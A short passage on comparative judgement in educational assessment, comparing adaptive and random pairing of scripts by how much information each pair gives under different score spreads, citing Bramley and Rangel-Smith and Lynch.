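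Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. The answer depends on how widely the scores vary. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. If scores follow a normal curve with that spread, a random pair gives on average about 50% as much information about the gap between its two scores as an evenly matched pair does. A pair with a gap of 1.5 gives only slightly more than this average, and a pair with a gap of 2.5 gives less. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with expert judges, random pairs give only about 17%. This fits their simulations, in which adaptive pairing with consistent judges reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.
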